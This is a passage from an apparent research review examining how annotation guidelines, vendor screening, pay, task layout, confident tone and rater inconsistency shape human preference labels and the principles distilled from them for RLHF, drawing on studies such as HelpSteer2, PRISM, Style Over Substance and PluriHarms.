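NVIDIA ranks correctness second in its guidelines, and the helpfulness scores closely track correctness. Annotators who followed the guidelines would produce this pattern, but so would annotators who had never read them and wanted true answers. The match is therefore not evidence of how much the annotators care about correctness.

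A match between a distilled rule and the annotation guidelines doesn't show that the rule is an artifact. Developers presumably write guidelines around qualities they expect people to want, so some overlap is likely even if annotators never read the guidelines.

Wang and colleagues told annotators to focus on substance. They then had a language model classify the annotators' written reasons, and it found stylistic factors such as friendliness or humour in only 5.9% of them. They take this as a sign that the guidance worked. It may have, but they had no comparison group without that guidance. Annotators who knew that charm was not an acceptable reason could also have been swayed by charm without mentioning it.

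The same ambiguity affects systems that learn rubrics from labels. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 16 experts to choose between pairs of long research reports, considering factors such as usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the query. They then trained a model to write scoring rubrics, rewarding it when a rubric gave the experts' preferred report the higher score. If such a rubric emphasises completeness, that may reflect what the experts value or the wording of their instructions. Part of the reward also depends on an LLM judge's rating of the rubric itself, so a criterion could survive because it raises that rating. Since Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them, the labels probably understate how much the experts care about accuracy.

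Arbitrary instructions are more useful than sensible ones for detecting whether annotators followed a guideline. Nearly everyone prefers correct answers, but few people would rank formatting above clarity, or always choose the shorter of two nearly equal responses, without being told to. If these habits appeared in NVIDIA's labels but not in labels from people who had never seen its guidelines, obedience would be a better explanation than the annotators' own values.

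NVIDIA's worked examples complicate this test. The one for "slightly better" compares two explanations of photosynthesis. The preferred explanation is more than twice as long as the other, and the written reasons for preferring it are its style, formatting and additional facts. Annotators who learned mainly from such examples could come to prefer longer responses, which the rules discourage. The paper reproduces only four examples from a larger set, so outsiders can't tell whether this one is typical.

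### Screening, review and pay

Vendors and developers also influence labels by choosing the annotators, checking their work and discarding some of it. A few papers document these practices fairly well, but none measures how the practices change the principles one could distil from the labels, so most of what follows about their effects is inference.

OpenAI chose its annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on which responses were better and which texts were sensitive, but made the final choice subjectively. Removing the guideline might therefore not reveal what people in general prefer. The annotators might sincerely hold the value and make the same choices without the guideline, but the value could be common among them only because the researchers selected for it.

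Annotators continue to learn what the developer wants after they are hired. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the ratings that NVIDIA collected alongside the preference labels, reports that the researchers worked with Scale AI to clarify edge cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. *HelpSteer* reports that Scale AI also runs discussion channels for its contractors, with trained moderators. These channels could spread a shared reading of the guidelines that appears in no published document.

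Bai and colleagues describe a common form of quality control called "golden" labels, although they did not rely on it. Researchers label a small set of examples themselves and mix these into the annotators' work. This gives annotators an incentive to match the researchers, and newcomers an incentive to match experienced colleagues. An annotator who can't tell which tasks are being scored has reason to give the expected answer on all of them, even when she prefers a different one.

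HelpSteer2 documents the heaviest filtering. About 1,000 annotators took part, and Scale AI removed the work of those whom it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others. As with the preference labels, Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest ratings of each response. Together, Scale AI and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 during collection and to 0.79 after a final round of filtering. Because several changes happened together, it is unclear from these figures how much of the rise came from clearer instructions and how much from removing dissent.

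Keeping only the closest ratings can discard preferences as well as errors. Suppose five annotators rate a response 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4 out of 4. The three closest ratings are 3, 4 and 4, so the filter drops the two lowest and raises the average from 2.4 to 3.7. The two annotators who gave the low ratings may have misread the prompt, but they may also have disliked being lectured, in which case no constitution distilled from the remaining ratings will include that preference. The researchers acknowledge that annotators can disagree because of individual preferences as well as misunderstandings.

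Agreement between annotators can be a misleading measure of quality. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues tried having crowdworkers review each other's choices, and found that people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A vendor that dismissed annotators for low scores could therefore lose those who took on hard questions, and the ones who remained might learn to make conventional choices. Anthropic did not filter workers this way, but it dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference.

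Pay may also have influenced annotators. Anthropic's regular MTurk workers were paid per task and usually produced 80% to 85% of a week's comparisons. Bai and colleagues say that paying per task encouraged quicker conversations, and it may also have encouraged quicker reading. PRISM paid £9 an hour and Community Alignment between $28 and $90. Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, but workers who want to stay on a project still have a reason to satisfy reviewers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators' preferences were influenced by being paid and by who gave the instructions.

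### What outsiders cannot check

Lambert noted that, as of 2026, no open model had fully open human preference data and collection methods. This is partly because a vendor's default terms often prohibit the buyer from publishing the data. Even the datasets in the table, which are unusually well documented, have gaps. The HH-RLHF paper shows modified versions of the basic instructions and excerpts from the longer ones, and HelpSteer2-Preference omits most of its examples.

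Without the full record, an auditor can't check whether a distilled principle repeats one of the developer's unpublished instructions or an answer that someone gave in a chat channel. The auditor also can't test whether the principle holds among the annotators whose work the vendor removed. If it holds only among those whose work was kept, the selection may have produced it.

If developers also released the date of each label and the version of the guidelines then in force, auditors could look for principles that gain weight just after the guidelines' wording changes. For example, if annotators' preference for short answers jumped in the week a developer first asked for brevity, that would be good evidence that the guidelines caused the change, provided the models and annotators had stayed the same.

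## Experiments that change instructions, task format or response style

An audit can show that a pattern in the labels matches a guideline, but only an experiment can show that the guideline caused it. In the studies below, researchers changed part of a labelling task and compared what people did, often after randomly assigning them to groups. Few involve choices between chatbot responses. Most concern related tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet is hate speech, and some of their results are more likely than others to hold for preference labels.

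### One goal, several questions

The closest experiments use a simple computer game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) taught people to drive a delivery vehicle around a grid. Each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one, and reaching a red marker adds 50. People then watched pairs of short drives and chose between them.

Everyone had learned the same scoring, so they had the same goal, at least within the game. But people with the same goal can still compare two drives in different ways. They can add up the points earned during each drive, or they can judge how far each drive falls short of the best possible moves, which the researchers call regret. The two methods conflict when one vehicle picks up a few coins while heading away from the marker and the other drives straight towards it without arriving. An RLHF algorithm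 has to assume that people use a particular method, and the researchers wanted to know whether they could get people to use it.

The researchers tried three kinds of change, each with a control group and random assignment. In one experiment, they displayed each drive's points or its regret on the screen, without telling participants to use the number. In another, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities, let them practise with feedback, and reworded the question to match. In the last, they changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

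| Change | People per group | Shift towards adding up points | Shift towards low regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then choices in a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| New question only | 9 | Small | Not significant |

The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. But the control group in that experiment already chose largely in line with regret, so there was little room for a shift.

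Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up as well as to the points earned. The clearest effect was instead a shift towards low regret.

If someone had distilled principles from these labels, those from the group trained to add up points might have yielded "choose the path that collects more points", and those from the group trained in regret might have yielded "choose the path that makes the best moves". A reader could easily take these for different values, although both groups had learned the same scoring.

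The results for the question alone are fragile. The statistical tests treat each label as a separate observation, but one person's labels tend to resemble each other, so with nine people per group the tests probably overstate significance. The researchers also assigned the goal, so the experiments can't show how instructions interact with values that people already hold. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most preference labelling for chatbots concerns single responses, where the two methods of judging largely coincide. This conflict would rarely arise there, but the more general finding, that training can change people's choices while their goal stays the same, seems likely to apply there too.

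In eight of ten comparisons, algorithms that learned from the influenced labels reached near-optimal driving more often than those that learned from the control group's labels. The researchers don't regard the influence as contamination, and they explain the result by saying that an algorithm can recover a goal more accurately when people's choices fit the model of choice it is built on. So a guideline that changes the labels can make them more informative about values, provided that whoever interprets the labels knows what the guideline was. Someone who distils principles from a published dataset often doesn't know that.

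### Guidelines, examples and single words

Detailed guidelines can have a very large effect. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, who all labelled the same 200 tweets for hate speech. One group gave their own views. The second received detailed guidelines and decided whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

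Agreement beyond chance was 0.20 among annotators who gave their own views and 0.78 among those with detailed guidelines. It was 0.15 in the control group, who were asked to apply criteria but given only a brief definition, so those instructions alone did not increase agreement. If preference labelling works similarly, annotators told to choose the more "helpful" response may rely mostly on their own ideas of helpfulness, while those given several pages of ranked criteria could apply the criteria instead. Principles distilled from the second group's labels would then mainly summarize the guidelines.

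Guidelines can also affect some people more than others. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) asked 1,013 Americans to decide which of 600 sentences about cloning or the minimum wage contained an argument. They adapted four sets of guidelines from earlier projects and randomly assigned one to each person. The loosest set counted any opinionated claim as an argument, and the strictest required evidence for or against a position. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men for each set.

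Under the loosest guidelines, the labels didn't differ significantly by politics or gender. Under the other three sets, they did, and conservative men marked more sentences as arguments than anyone else. A researcher who used only the loosest guidelines might have concluded that politics didn't affect the labels. Strictness doesn't fully explain the pattern, since the loosest guidelines also produced low agreement between groups.

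Judging whether a sentence contains an argument is quite different from choosing a response, but the experiment shows that a guideline doesn't always affect everyone's choices equally. If preference labels from conservatives and liberals produced different constitutions, labels collected under a single set of guidelines couldn't show whether the guidelines had increased the difference.

Examples in guidelines probably influence annotators too. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues studied 14 benchmarks for which crowdworkers had written test questions. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared a word pattern, and about 61% of the questions the crowdworkers wrote used the same pattern. In a set of questions about how long events last, all three examples used a "how long" pattern, and so did 88% of the collected questions, even though the crowdworkers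 could have asked "What is the duration of...?"

For two benchmarks, Parmar and colleagues compared questions collected with and without examples. The pattern was substantially less common without examples, which suggests that such matches don't only reflect the nature of the task. Preference annotators can't copy wording in this way because they don't write the responses, but they could learn from examples what a winning response looks like, which is the concern about NVIDIA's photosynthesis example.

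Even a single word in the guidelines may influence the data people produce. In *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues* (2021), Hansen and Søgaard examined conversations in which trained people played a digital assistant and asked others about their tastes. The guidelines used the word "like", and so did the conversations. A model trained on them lost 5.3 percentage points of performance when the researchers replaced "like" with a synonym, and performance fell by 13.2% on conversations from outside the dataset. The experiment changed the test data and not the guidelines, so it shows directly that the model relied on the word. It is reasonable to infer that the word came from the guidelines, but the experiment did not test this. The drop on outside conversations may also have other causes, since those conversations differ in more than one word.

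### Instructions for judging chatbot responses

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) includes a rare comparison of instructions in actual preference labelling. When annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, their labels improved a reward model by 0.4 points. When they also saw notes written by a language model, covering the type of task, the qualities to look for and some annotation guidelines, the improvement rose to 1.1 points. Adding search engines and advanced language models raised it to 3.2.

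The difference between the basic set-up and the one with notes is hard to interpret because each used a different subset of the data. The researchers had found beforehand that reward models trained on these subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, almost as much as the 0.7 points the notes seemed to add. The score also measures how useful the labels were for training, not which considerations influenced the annotators. The larger gain from search engines suggests that annotators often lacked the knowledge to pick the response they would have wanted. If so, some patterns in ordinary preference labels come from annotators not knowing which response is right.

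In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowdworkers pairs of responses and asked them to rate each response from 1 to 5. One group used whatever criteria they considered important. A separate group first checked each response for a list of errors, such as irrelevance, repetition or refusing a reasonable request, and then rated it. Almost every error on the list was more strongly linked to the overall rating in the group that had checked for errors. The researchers conclude that the list primed people to weigh those errors more heavily.

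Some of this increase would probably have appeared without any priming. In the group that checked for errors, the same people reported the errors and gave the ratings, so someone who thought a response was irrelevant would tend to rate it lower. For the other group, the researchers had to compare the ratings with errors reported by different people, and disagreement over what counts as irrelevant would weaken the measured link between errors and ratings.

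The average ratings don't have this problem, and they changed only a little. People who had no list rated Falcon 40B slightly higher than MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76. Those who had checked for errors rated MPT 30B higher, by 3.77 to 3.66. MPT 30B made fewer errors of most kinds, so this change is what one would expect if the list made errors matter more to people. NVIDIA's annotators also score several qualities before they choose, so a constitution distilled from their labels may exaggerate how much they would care about those qualities without that step.

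### One screen or two, one response or two

The layout of a task can change the labels annotators give, even when the definitions are identical. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task with 3,000 tweets. In every version, annotators decided whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. The versions differed only in how the screens divided and ordered these decisions.

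| Version | Offensive language (%) | Hate speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 |

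The single-screen design, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common in practice, produced the fewest labels of both kinds. The order of the questions also affected the labels, possibly because annotators got tired.

The researchers then trained language models on the labels from each version. The models' predictions for the same tweets differed noticeably, with agreement from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. But the models predicted labels from their own version no better than labels from the others. This suggests that the layout mainly affected how readily people applied a label, rather than giving each group its own idea of what was offensive. This is uncertain because the experiment didn't include two separate groups using the same version. Their labels would also have differed somewhat, and that difference is the baseline for judging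 the effect of layout.

Preference labels should be less sensitive to this kind of effect. If a layout makes annotators more likely to find fault, they will find more fault with both responses, so their choice between the two may not change. The effect could still matter where annotators can declare a tie or rate the strength of their preference.

Choosing between two responses is only one way to collect preferences. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students label 720 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data in two ways. In one task, the students rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and picked the better one or neither. The same students judged the same responses in both tasks, at different times, so the researchers could compare each student's choice with the one implied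 by their ratings.

Students' choices matched their ratings 60% of the time. In most of the other cases, the student had a preference in one format but not in the other, and in about 12% the preferences were opposite. Agreement between different students was similar in both formats, which doesn't clearly support developers' common assumption that choosing is more reliable than rating. The pairs students disagreed about also differed a good deal between formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure related but different things.

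That may be true, but the experiment can't establish it. The students didn't repeat either task in the same format, so some of the mismatches are probably ordinary inconsistency. The researchers point out that students matched themselves across formats less well than they matched each other within a format. But this holds only after removing the pairs on which students disagreed most, which necessarily raises agreement between students. In the full data, students matched themselves across formats better than they matched each other within a format, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.50 compared with about 0.40.

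A better test for distilled principles would be to estimate their weights from both choices and ratings. If choosing exaggerates the weight of whatever people consider most important, as it did in the highway safety experiment, the weight of accuracy relative to clarity should be larger in the choices than in the ratings.

People can also avoid an answer because it requires extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly varied a task in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When people had to correct any figure they marked as wrong, they accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. This task is very different from preference labelling, because each figure is either right or wrong. But an interface that required an explanation only for strong preferences might similarly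 lead people to report fewer strong preferences than they have.

### Confident answers and correct answers

Audits find that people often favour assertive responses. A principle distilled from their labels might be "choose the response that sounds confident", but the labels alone don't show whether people enjoy a confident tone or take it as a sign that the response is right.

Hosking and colleagues investigated this by giving language models hidden instructions to be either cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in the responses and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of about 60 responses of each kind themselves. The table shows the percentage of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

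| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowdworkers missed many errors in all three kinds of response, especially the authoritative ones. They reported errors in authoritative responses less than a tenth as often as the researchers did, compared with more than half as often in cautious responses. The samples are small, and the researchers knew what they were looking for, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a confident tone makes people less likely to notice mistakes.

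Crowdworkers also gave the cautious responses the lowest ratings for overall quality. Across all the responses, perceived assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. But the hidden instructions changed more than the tone, so these results are weaker evidence about tone than they seem. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model in cautious mode said it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead. In authoritative mode it gave a recipe, which anyone who wanted sloe gin would prefer however it was phrased.

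To find out whether annotators respond to tone itself, researchers have to hold the content fixed. Suppose one response says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and another says that it probably does, as far as the writer knows. If annotators consistently prefer the first, the reason can't be a factual error in the second, since both give the same true fact. In ordinary data, annotators could always be preferring confident responses for their content, because those responses may also be more accurate or more complete.

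Even when two responses have the same content, annotators may choose the confident one because they believe it is more accurate. To test this, researchers could tell some annotators that an expert has checked both responses and found them correct. Annotators who like confident prose should still choose the confident version, while those who were using tone to judge accuracy should become roughly indifferent. Training a model to sound confident would please the first group but exploit the second group's mistake of treating confidence as a sign of accuracy.

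Hedges can also be part of a response's content. Saying that an unproven treatment may work is more accurate than calling it effective, while a settled fact, such as that water boils when heated enough, needs no hedge. An experiment that varies hedging should therefore include both settled and unsettled questions. Annotators who care about accuracy should prefer the confident version for settled questions and the hedged version for unsettled ones, provided they know which questions are settled.

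Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled the content more closely. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English, and then edited the answers by hand. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 people with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a higher number means more wins.

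| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical errors, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors above short, correct ones. Some of the errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of yoga and flute-playing.

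The ratings also show that crowdworkers responded to length about as much as experts did but largely overlooked major errors. Counting a tie as half a win, the standard formula implies that a long correct answer would beat a short correct one about 67% of the time with crowdworkers and 68% with experts. A correct answer would beat an equally long one with major errors only 59% of the time with crowdworkers, compared with 83% with experts. More random answering by crowdworkers would not explain this pattern alone, because it should have weakened both preferences. The experts' ratings could be off by tens of points, since some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons, but the gap on errors is wide.

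Wu and Aji have some evidence on whether annotators overlooked errors or didn't care about them. In a second round, they asked people to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. The crowdworkers still rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 and 963). People who had noticed the errors but considered them unimportant should have marked those answers down for accuracy. Most crowdworkers probably didn't notice the errors, even though the interface made them wait 20 seconds before submitting. A principle such as "choose the more detailed response, even if it contains errors" would fit their labels well but misrepresent their values.

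The preference for length is less clear. Wu and Aji note that the judging criteria included level of detail, so some preference for longer answers is unsurprising.

More recent experiments on tone have mainly tested language models as judges. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers rewrote scientific papers to change how confident they sounded. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three AI reviewers, and so did adding emphatic words to the hesitant versions. By contrast, *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a preference for hedges in VLFeedback, a set of responses about images that GPT-4V rated. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones.

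AI judges may reward hedging in one setting and penalise it in another, and neither result can replace a repeat of Hosking and colleagues' experiment with people and fixed content. The results still matter for datasets that use AI ratings as preference labels, because a principle favouring careful wording that is distilled from such a dataset might reflect a tendency of the model that supplied the ratings.

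### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomly assigned annotators to two different sets of guidelines, distilled principles from each group's preference labels, and compared the results. Such a study would be the most direct test of whether distilled principles reproduce the guidelines, and it wouldn't be especially difficult to run.

All the annotators would come from the same vendor, earn the same pay and label the same pairs of responses. The first group's instructions would ask them to choose the response they would rather receive. The second group's instructions would add that they should prefer the shorter response when the two are otherwise equal, and the third group's would add that they should prefer the longer one in that case.

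The three constitutions would probably differ even if the guidelines didn't. Clifford and colleagues found that both the principles and the verdicts can vary even when the labels are the same. The researchers would therefore need to split the first group in half at random, distil principles from each half, and use the difference between the halves as a baseline. They could also pool the principles from every group, have one model decide once which response each principle favours, and then estimate the weight of each principle in each group. Because the responses and verdicts would be the same for every group, any difference in the weights would have to come from the annotators' choices.

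The experiment could be fairly small. If the extra sentence raised the share of people choosing the shorter response from 50% to 60%, detecting this reliably would take about 385 independent choices per group. If each person labeled 20 pairs and their choices were slightly alike, it would take roughly 750 choices, from fewer than 40 people per group. A principle that applies to only one pair in ten would need about 4,000 labels per group, which is still small compared with the datasets that developers buy.

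If the principle "choose the shorter response" emerged only from the group told to prefer shorter responses, it would be an effect of the guidelines. If it emerged from all three groups, including the one told to prefer longer responses, it must have come from the annotators themselves. It could still be a habit rather than a value, such as choosing whichever response takes less time to read.

A one-off experiment would probably understate the effect of real guidelines, which annotators absorb over weeks of feedback and correction. A developer could measure that effect during an ordinary contract by giving each revision of its guidelines to a random half of the annotators for the first few weeks while the other half kept the old version.

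## Fatigue, order effects and repeated ratings

Annotators' choices can vary even when the instructions, the layout and the responses stay the same. Few researchers have measured this by having people label the same pair twice, so much of the evidence comes from chance repeats in published datasets and from other rating tasks.

### The same pairs, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, includes a small repeat test. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. A model wrote one answer with access to personal information about them and the other without it. Participants could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

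Annotators preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Preferences they had first described as strong stayed the same in 34 of 46 cases (74%), and slight ones in 17 of 29 (59%). Because the slight preferences were so inconsistent, the researchers tested their models only on pairs with strong preferences.

The 68% match rate is somewhat better than it looks, because anyone who answered "about the same" the second time counted as a mismatch. A person choosing at random would have matched less than half the time, or about 41% if they chose ties as often as annotators did in the full study (18%). But the sample is small, so chance could easily shift the 68% by ten points in either direction, and it could also explain the gap between strong and slight preferences.

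Leaving ties aside, the result fits two different accounts. The annotators may have had a mild preference on every pair and chosen their favourite 80% of the time, which gives a match rate of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they may have had a fixed preference on 36% of the pairs and flipped a coin on the rest, which gives 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. A third round of ratings wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict three identical choices on 52% of the pairs. The test therefore can't show whether the inconsistent labels contain any information about what the annotators prefer.

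People seem more consistent about general statements than about particular choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences, although 47% edited it. The participants then talked to four models at once, ranked them, and rated each on a slider. Their top-ranked model was also their highest-rated only 69% of the time, even though they gave both judgements in one sitting and about the same conversations.

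The 92% is probably too high, since people easily agree with their own words. The 69% reflects the switch in formats as well as inconsistency. Still, we would expect this contrast if people have fairly stable broad preferences but struggle to say which of several similar responses suits them best. If so, a principle's weight could be more stable than the individual labels.

### Two scores for one greeting

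Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report much less reassuring results in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They used embeddings to find cases in PRISM, an existing dataset, in which one person had scored nearly the same material twice. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. In an extreme case, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the prompt was "Hello" and the response was "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

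The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the responses were identical in only 65. In the other 71 pairs, part of the gap in ratings could reflect an ordinary preference for one response over another, which the sliders were meant to record.

In 44 of the 65 pairs, the same model had also written both responses. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 by hand into their four categories of response, classing 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The 57% is a share of cases already selected for being inconsistent, and those 25 cases make up less than 4% of all 683 pairs.

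The sorting also depended on whether the researchers thought anyone could have a stable preference about the content. They thought nobody could have one about generic content such as a greeting, so they classified all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases concerned value-laden topics, and none of them was classified as a non-attitude. These PRISM cases therefore provide almost no evidence about value judgments, the kind Ghafouri and colleagues consider most important for alignment.

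The 44 cases are also probably not all repeats over time. Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as ratings from different occasions, but after the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model together, and a model can write the same short reply twice. In one case, a participant wrote "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" and gave scores of 100 and 50 to a reply that mentions tips on investing. Hardly anyone would type that sentence in two conversations and get the same reply each time, so both scores probably came from one screen. This explains the three "Hello" scores only in part, because they must have come from at least two screens. Four of the nine PRISM examples that the researchers print also include a score of exactly 50, although participants couldn't see the numbers. If the slider started in the middle, some people may not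 have moved it.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports a different set of 44 cases, in which one person's prompt drew identical responses, usually from two models in the same family. The median gap between the person's scores was 1 point and the average 5.8. When different people rated an identical exchange, the average gap was 35.4. Nearly all of the one-person duplicates appeared together, so the small gaps show how precisely people use the slider but are little evidence of whether they would give the same score a week later. But nobody selected these cases for inconsistency, and they make the "Hello" ratings look unusual. One participant who received the same greeting from three models rated it 97, 93 and 97.

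Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of the similar pairs they rated, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 20%. A robustness check in their appendix, using the same similarity cutoff, found that 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. Those pairs can't all be repeats. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to each opening prompt, which makes up to six pairs per prompt, so the opening prompts of the 8,011 conversations could alone produce up to about 48,000 pairs with the same prompt but different responses. If the 43,933 pairs include pairs of this kind, most of the "inconsistencies" are people liking some responses more than others.

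Conflicting scores for identical texts are a sign of how noisy the ratings of different responses may be. They can't create a false principle by themselves. Two copies of a greeting have the same length, tone and accuracy, so a choice between them is no evidence for or against any rule.

### Two wordings of one request

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, not choices between responses. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of prompts with similar embeddings, which let them compare two ratings by the same person 673 times. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of these comparisons (36%). One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

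Texts with similar embeddings can still deserve different ratings, and the researchers thought this was true of four of the seven pairs. For example, they expected people to be more worried by a question about pupils' personal details than by one about how a school records grades. The percentages in their appendix imply that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons, the annotator had noticed a real difference between the two prompts and rated them as the researchers expected.

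The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are better evidence. Across these, 17% of the comparisons differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Differed by more than 30 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2 |
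| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2 |

Large swings in individual ratings were about equally common for the app and the reactor, but only the reactor's average changed much. Some people found the first wording of the app question more harmful and others the second, so the differences nearly cancelled out. The second wording of the reactor question lowered the average by 15 points. If ratings like these were used as training data, the swings on the app question would mostly add noise, but those on the reactor question could produce a rule that few people would endorse if they saw it written down, perhaps that ignoring an alarm is worse than disabling an automatic shutdown.

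This assumes that the two reactor prompts are the same request. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher made that judgment, and "maximize reactor power output" sounds more like an engineering goal than "rapidly increase reactivity". Some annotators may have been responding to the apparent purpose of the request. Others may not have known what boron does in a reactor, and so had little to base a rating on. The researchers' follow-up survey on wording provides little further evidence because it covered only 15 people and two pairs of prompts. Two participants (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart.

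### Removing inconsistent annotators

If some annotators are much less consistent than others, a developer might want to drop their labels. Ghafouri and colleagues tested what this would do to PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts into topics, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within a topic / variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings

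A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings varied as much across prompts on one topic as across prompts picked at random. A lower ratio was treated as evidence of more valid preferences.

However, the ratio doesn't involve repeated items, and prompts on the same topic can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a request for a helpline to a request for a method. Someone who rates them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 will get a high ratio, but may well be judging more carefully than someone who finds the whole topic alarming, rates them all 90 and gets a ratio of zero.

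The half of the annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments. An equally plausible explanation is that people who judge by topic tend to be stricter than people who weigh the details of each request. The abstract also describes the 13-point gap between the halves as the effect of filtering, but removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

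The most quoted result is that filtering out "highly inconsistent" annotators, meaning the less consistent half, reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with draws from all the annotators, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

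The 17 changed verdicts are 11% of PluriHarms' 150 prompts. The paper doesn't explain how it got 18.6%, but adding the 11 verdicts changed by the opposite filter gives 28, or 18.7% of the prompts. If the published figure was calculated this way, it combines the effects of two opposite filters, and a developer would use only one of them.

Even 11% is a large share of verdicts to depend on whose ratings are kept. But the changed verdicts aren't necessarily closer to what people value. The filter selects stricter raters, so it would change some verdicts even if everyone were equally reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model. A constitution distilled from the filtered ratings would probably be more cautious than one distilled from all of them, and someone who read only the constitution couldn't tell that the filter was the reason.

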